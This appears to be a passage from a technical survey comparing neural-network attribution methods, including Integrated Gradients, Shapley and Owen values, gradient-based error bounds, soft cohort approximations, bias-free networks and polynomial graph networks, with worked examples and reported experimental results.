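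Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that Integrated Gradients splits a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, feature 1 gets $100/101$ of the credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature half. They consider the equal split naive, but it is reasonable for describing what happens when a feature is missing, since the product is zero without either one. The proportional split describes how the output responds as all the inputs grow together.

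Each method also has its own axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that treats symmetric features alike. Others later found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four corrected results. One uses efficiency, linearity, the null player axiom and a monotonicity condition. Under the monotonicity condition, if one feature's slope never exceeds another's anywhere between baseline and input, its attribution per unit of change can't be larger either. The condition also covers comparisons between features of different models. This result applies to analytic functions, which are smoother than ReLU networks.

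For one fixed baseline and input, the two methods agree more often. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, prove this for products in which every factor is the same function, once each feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and for sums of such products. (This is Art Owen, a statistician, not Guillermo Owen.)

A method can match the Shapley value without matching the Owen value. In the spending example, Integrated Gradients gives the price and exchange rate a total of 77.4, while their Owen values total 76.5. All three rules agree for every partition if the multilinear part involves only pairs of features.

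A hybrid method could keep each group's Owen total. It would take the groups one at a time in random order, moving all of a group's features together along a straight line from baseline to input. Each group's average contribution would be its Shapley value in the quotient game, and the gradients would only split that total among the group's members. In the spending example, this gives the exact Owen values. Nobody appears to have published or tested such a method.

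### Two interchangeable sensors

In the small network from the earlier sections, the partial derivatives for features 1 and 2 don't exist on the second half of the line from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$, where the output is above zero. The two features are equal at every point on this line, and the maximum of two numbers has a kink where they are equal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use $\max(x_1, x_2)$ as an example for which Integrated Gradients is undefined.

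Automatic differentiation still returns a gradient, because the common libraries set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. The inner unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, then has slope 0 along the whole line. Once $\alpha$ exceeds $\tfrac12$, the computed gradient is $(12, 0, 12)$, so Integrated Gradients gives $(6, 0, 6)$. Feature 2 gets 0 even though it is interchangeable with feature 1. Writing the larger number as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ doesn't change the function, but it changes the Integrated Gradients result to $(0, 6, 6)$. Gradient times input gives $(12, 0, 12)$ for the original version, which adds up to 24 instead of 12.

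Small differences between the sensors have the same effect. At the input $(1, 0.99, 1)$, the derivatives exist along almost the entire line and Integrated Gradients is correctly $(6, 0, 6)$. At $(0.99, 1, 1)$, it is $(0, 6, 6)$. The Shapley values barely change. At the first of these inputs, they are $(2.04, 1.98, 7.98)$.

Smoothing the network makes the split equal. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU with a parameter $\beta$ that controls how sharply it bends:

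$$s_\beta(z) = \frac{\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})}{\beta}$$

The slope of softplus at zero is $\tfrac12$ for every $\beta$. If softplus replaces both ReLU units, the attributions approach $(3, 3, 6)$ as $\beta$ grows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that such smoothed attributions converge to those of the original network when almost all of the line avoids the kinks. The small network doesn't meet this condition, so the limit differs from what automatic differentiation returns.

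The limit $(3,3,6)$ happens to equal the Owen values for the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$. This is a coincidence, as a second network shows:

$$12 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2\max(x_1, x_2) + x_3 - 2\big)$$

It has the same output as the small network for all eight coalitions, so its Owen values are also $(3,3,6)$. The smoothed version of Integrated Gradients approaches $(4,4,4)$, because it also depends on the outputs between the baseline and the input.

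Expected Gradients has the same problem if all the baselines lie on the kink. With half the records at $(0,0,0)$ and half at $(1,1,1)$, it gives $(3, 0, 3)$, while the marginal Owen values are $(1.5, 1.5, 3)$. If the sensors had independent noise, feature 1 would get more of the attribution with some baselines and feature 2 with others, so the average would be more even between them.

### An error bound for Owen values

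No published method appears to estimate a network's Owen values from gradients with a proved error bound. Published estimators, such as those of *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* and Rashid and colleagues, evaluate coalitions instead. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* also evaluates coalitions. It uses KernelSHAP for both steps, and the total number of samples is the product of the numbers used in each step.

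For smooth networks, however, an elementary bound follows from calculus. Suppose that the second derivative of $f$ with respect to features $i$ and $j$ never exceeds $M_{ij}$ in absolute value when every feature lies between its baseline and input values. When feature $i$ joins a coalition $C$, its marginal contribution with a fixed baseline is

$$d_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(z_s)\,ds$$

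At the point $z_s$, the features in $C$ have their input values, feature $i$ has the value $x'_i + s\,d_i$, and the remaining features are at the baseline.

Gradient times input uses the slope at $x$ instead of at $z_s$. The two points differ by $d_j$ in every absent feature $j$ and by $(1-s)d_i$ in feature $i$. A difference of $d_j$ in feature $j$ can change the slope by at most $M_{ij}|d_j|$. In the orders that Owen's definition permits, every other feature is absent half the time when $i$ arrives, because reversing a permitted order gives another permitted order. The factor $1-s$ also averages $\tfrac12$. Therefore

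$$|G_i - \mathrm{Ow}_i| \le \tfrac12\,|d_i| \sum_j M_{ij}\,|d_j|$$

where the sum includes $j = i$. One forward and one backward pass give estimates for all the features, although finding the $M_{ij}$ takes extra work.

The factor $\tfrac12$ can't be improved. For $f = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, gradient times input gives $(1,1)$ and the Owen values are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Here $M_{12} = 1$ and $M_{11} = M_{22} = 0$, so the bound is $\tfrac12$, which equals the error.

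The bound holds for every partition, and for nested groups too, because the reversal argument doesn't depend on the groups. If the bound is small, the choice of groups can't matter much. But the sum has one term per feature, so it can grow quickly with the number of features. With 784 pixels that each change by 1 and second derivatives of up to 0.01, the bound is 3.9.

Taking the gradient halfway between baseline and input is usually better. Seen from the midpoint, every other feature is too high by half its change as often as it is too low, so the first-order errors cancel. If $T_{ijk}$ limits the third derivatives in the same way, then

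$$\Big|\,d_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(\frac{x + x'}{2}\Big) - \mathrm{Ow}_i\Big| \le \tfrac18\,|d_i| \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|d_j|\,|d_k|$$

This estimate also takes one gradient and is exact for quadratic functions. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$, it gives feature 3 a value of $\tfrac14$ instead of $\tfrac12$, which is again the largest error the bound allows. By the same reasoning, Integrated Gradients differs from the Owen value by at most the same expression with $\tfrac16$ in place of $\tfrac18$, if the integral is computed exactly.

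### Why the bound excludes ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and setting $M_{ij} = 0$ would give an error bound of zero. For the small network, however, gradient times input gives $(12, 0, 12)$ and the Owen values are $(3, 3, 6)$, so the actual errors are 9, 3 and 6. The zero bound is wrong because the proof bounds the change in slope by adding up second derivatives, which leaves out the jumps in slope at the kinks.

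Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation doesn't fix the bound, because the bound weakens as the approximation gets closer. Softplus with parameter $\beta$ differs from ReLU by at most $\ln(2)/\beta$, but its second derivative at zero is $\beta/4$. With $\beta = 100$, the outputs of a single unit differ by less than 0.007, while the second derivative reaches 25.

For smooth networks, the $M_{ij}$ could come from methods such as the one in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024), which computes rigorous limits on second derivatives. Its cruder bounds, which use only the largest slope, also apply to ReLU networks. If the slope for feature $i$ always lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, and the input isn't on a kink, then the feature's Owen value and its gradient times input both lie between $d_i l_i$ and $d_i u_i$, so they differ by at most $|d_i|(u_i - l_i)$. In the small network,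 every slope ranges from 0 to 12, so this bound is 12, which is the entire output. The method of Boetius and colleagues gives tighter certified bounds, but for Shapley values and with much more computation.

### Soft cohorts in place of the network

Hama and colleagues approximate a version of the conditional Shapley value by applying Integrated Gradients to a different function. They start from cohort Shapley, in which $v(S)$ is the average output over all records that are similar to the input $x$ in every feature in $S$. The analyst decides what counts as similar. The method needs only a table of records and outputs, so it works for proprietary models and never creates unrealistic inputs.

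Computing these Shapley values exactly still takes exponential time. Hama and colleagues therefore let records drop out gradually. Each feature $j$ has a number $z_j$ between 0 and 1, and a record that differs from $x$ in the features $J$ gets the weight

$$\prod_{j \in J} (1 - z_j)$$

The new function is the weighted average output. When every $z_j$ is 0 or 1, it equals $v(S)$ for the coalition of features with $z_j = 1$. Integrating its gradient from all zeros to all ones gives the attributions. Computing each gradient takes time proportional to the number of records times the number of features.

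If "similar" means "equal", cohort Shapley values are conditional Shapley values. For the small network and the earlier data in which the two sensors always agree, these values were $(2, 2, 5)$. The approximation gives $(1.96, 1.96, 5.08)$.

Hama and colleagues tested it on a neural network that predicts the mass of electron pairs from 16 measurements at CERN. They added features in order of attribution and gave higher scores to methods whose top features changed the result sooner. The result was the average output of similar records in one test and the network's output after replacing input values in the other.

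| Method | Score with similar records | Score with replaced inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley, exact | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| Gradient approximation | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients on the network | 2.3 | 18.3 |
| KernelSHAP | not tested | 18.5 |

The two columns use different baselines, so results can be compared only within a column. The approximation stays close to cohort Shapley in both. The family of methods whose value function matches the test performs best.

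On a second dataset, which described molecules with 1,024 binary features, computing exact values was infeasible, and the approximation scored much better than random sampling. For one molecule, the attributions added up to 1.620 instead of 1.658 because of error in the numerical integration.

The theory supports the approximation less strongly than the experiments do. The approximation would be exact if the weighted average were multilinear. Hama and colleagues prove that, with many features, the average is nearly multilinear over most of the cube of possible $z$. This doesn't bound the error of the attributions, because the integral follows only the cube's diagonal, which has no volume and starts where the approximation is poorest. Suppose 1,999 other records each differ from the input in 512 of 1,024 features. Their total weight falls below 0.01 once $z$ reaches about 0.024. By then, the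 average has moved almost all the way to the output being explained, so nearly all the credit comes from the first 2.4% of the path, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### One pass for networks without bias terms

Hesse and colleagues avoid the integral by changing the network. They remove the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. With ReLU units and standard pooling layers, scaling the input then scales the output by the same factor:

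$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) \quad \text{for } \alpha \ge 0$$

The gradient is constant along the line from zero to $x$, so averaging it changes nothing. With a zero baseline, gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients exactly, at the cost of one forward and one backward pass. (If the output scales as $\alpha^k$, one also has to divide by $k$.)

Removing the bias terms reduced accuracy only slightly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the correct label was among the network's top five predictions, and the average relative difference between gradient times input and numerically computed Integrated Gradients.

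| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.2% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.4% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The remaining differences come from the numerical integration. Speed matters most when training uses attributions at every step, for example to discourage a network from relying on certain features. In one such experiment with medical survey data, Expected Gradients needed about 32 samples per step to match the one-pass method. With more samples, Expected Gradients did slightly better, which Hesse and colleagues attribute to the one-pass method's fixed zero baseline and lack of biases.

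The guarantee applies only to Integrated Gradients. For the network $12 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, the one-pass method gives $(24, -12)$, but the Shapley and Owen values are $(18, -6)$. The guarantee doesn't cover the small network, because its outer unit contains the constant $-1$. Hesse and colleagues also warn that a zero baseline tends to give little credit to features whose values are near zero.

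### Exact integrals for polynomial graph networks

Graph networks process data such as molecules by passing information between neighbouring nodes. In *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) compute the integral exactly for PolyGIN, a graph network of their own design. PolyGIN replaces ReLU with $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned, and uses only linear operations elsewhere.

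Each such block can at most double the degree of the polynomial, so after $L$ blocks the output has degree at most $2^L$. The slope along the line then has degree at most $2^L - 1$, and Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates it exactly with $2^{L-1}$ points. The networks in the experiments had four blocks, so they needed eight gradients. With eight points, the sum of the attributions matched the change in output up to rounding error, while the usual numerical rules had visible errors.

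PolyGIN's accuracy was within one percentage point of a standard graph network's on all five benchmarks, which covered molecules, text and synthetic graphs. It was slightly higher on one and slightly lower on the others. Feng and colleagues also report that their attributions identify important nodes better than five other methods do. They credit this to the combination of architecture and attribution method, so it isn't clear how much the exact integral contributes.

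The number of points doubles with each added block, and ten blocks would need 512. The guarantee doesn't cover ReLU or softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, so the attributions explain the score before softmax.

Even an exact integral is not an Owen value. A network with two blocks can represent $x_1^2x_2$, for which the exact integral gives attributions of $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$. Feng and colleagues score each node by adding up the attributions of its features. If the nodes are treated as groups, these scores can differ from the Owen totals, as they do for price and exchange rate in the spending example.

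### Passing uncertainty through the layers

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, Ancona and colleagues estimate Shapley values directly, without using gradients. For each coalition size, their method considers a random coalition of that size, which makes the weighted sum entering each neuron random too. It computes the mean and variance of these sums without sampling coalitions and passes them from layer to layer, treating each sum as approximately normal. The difference between the mean outputs with and without feature $i$ estimates the feature's average marginal contribution at that size, and averaging these estimates over all sizes gives an estimate of its Shapley value.

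The number of passes grows with the square of the number of features if the method uses every size, and more slowly if it uses only some of them. For a large image, this is many more passes than Integrated Gradients needs. The normal approximation also introduces an error that more computation can't remove, and Ancona and colleagues assess how large this error is by experiment.

The method would need different variances to estimate Owen values, because the features of another group are either all present or all absent. Suppose ten features each add 1 to a neuron's sum when present, and each is present with probability $\tfrac12$. The sum has a variance of 2.5 if the features are independent. If they form one group, the sum is either 0 or 10, so its variance is 25 and a normal distribution describes it poorly.
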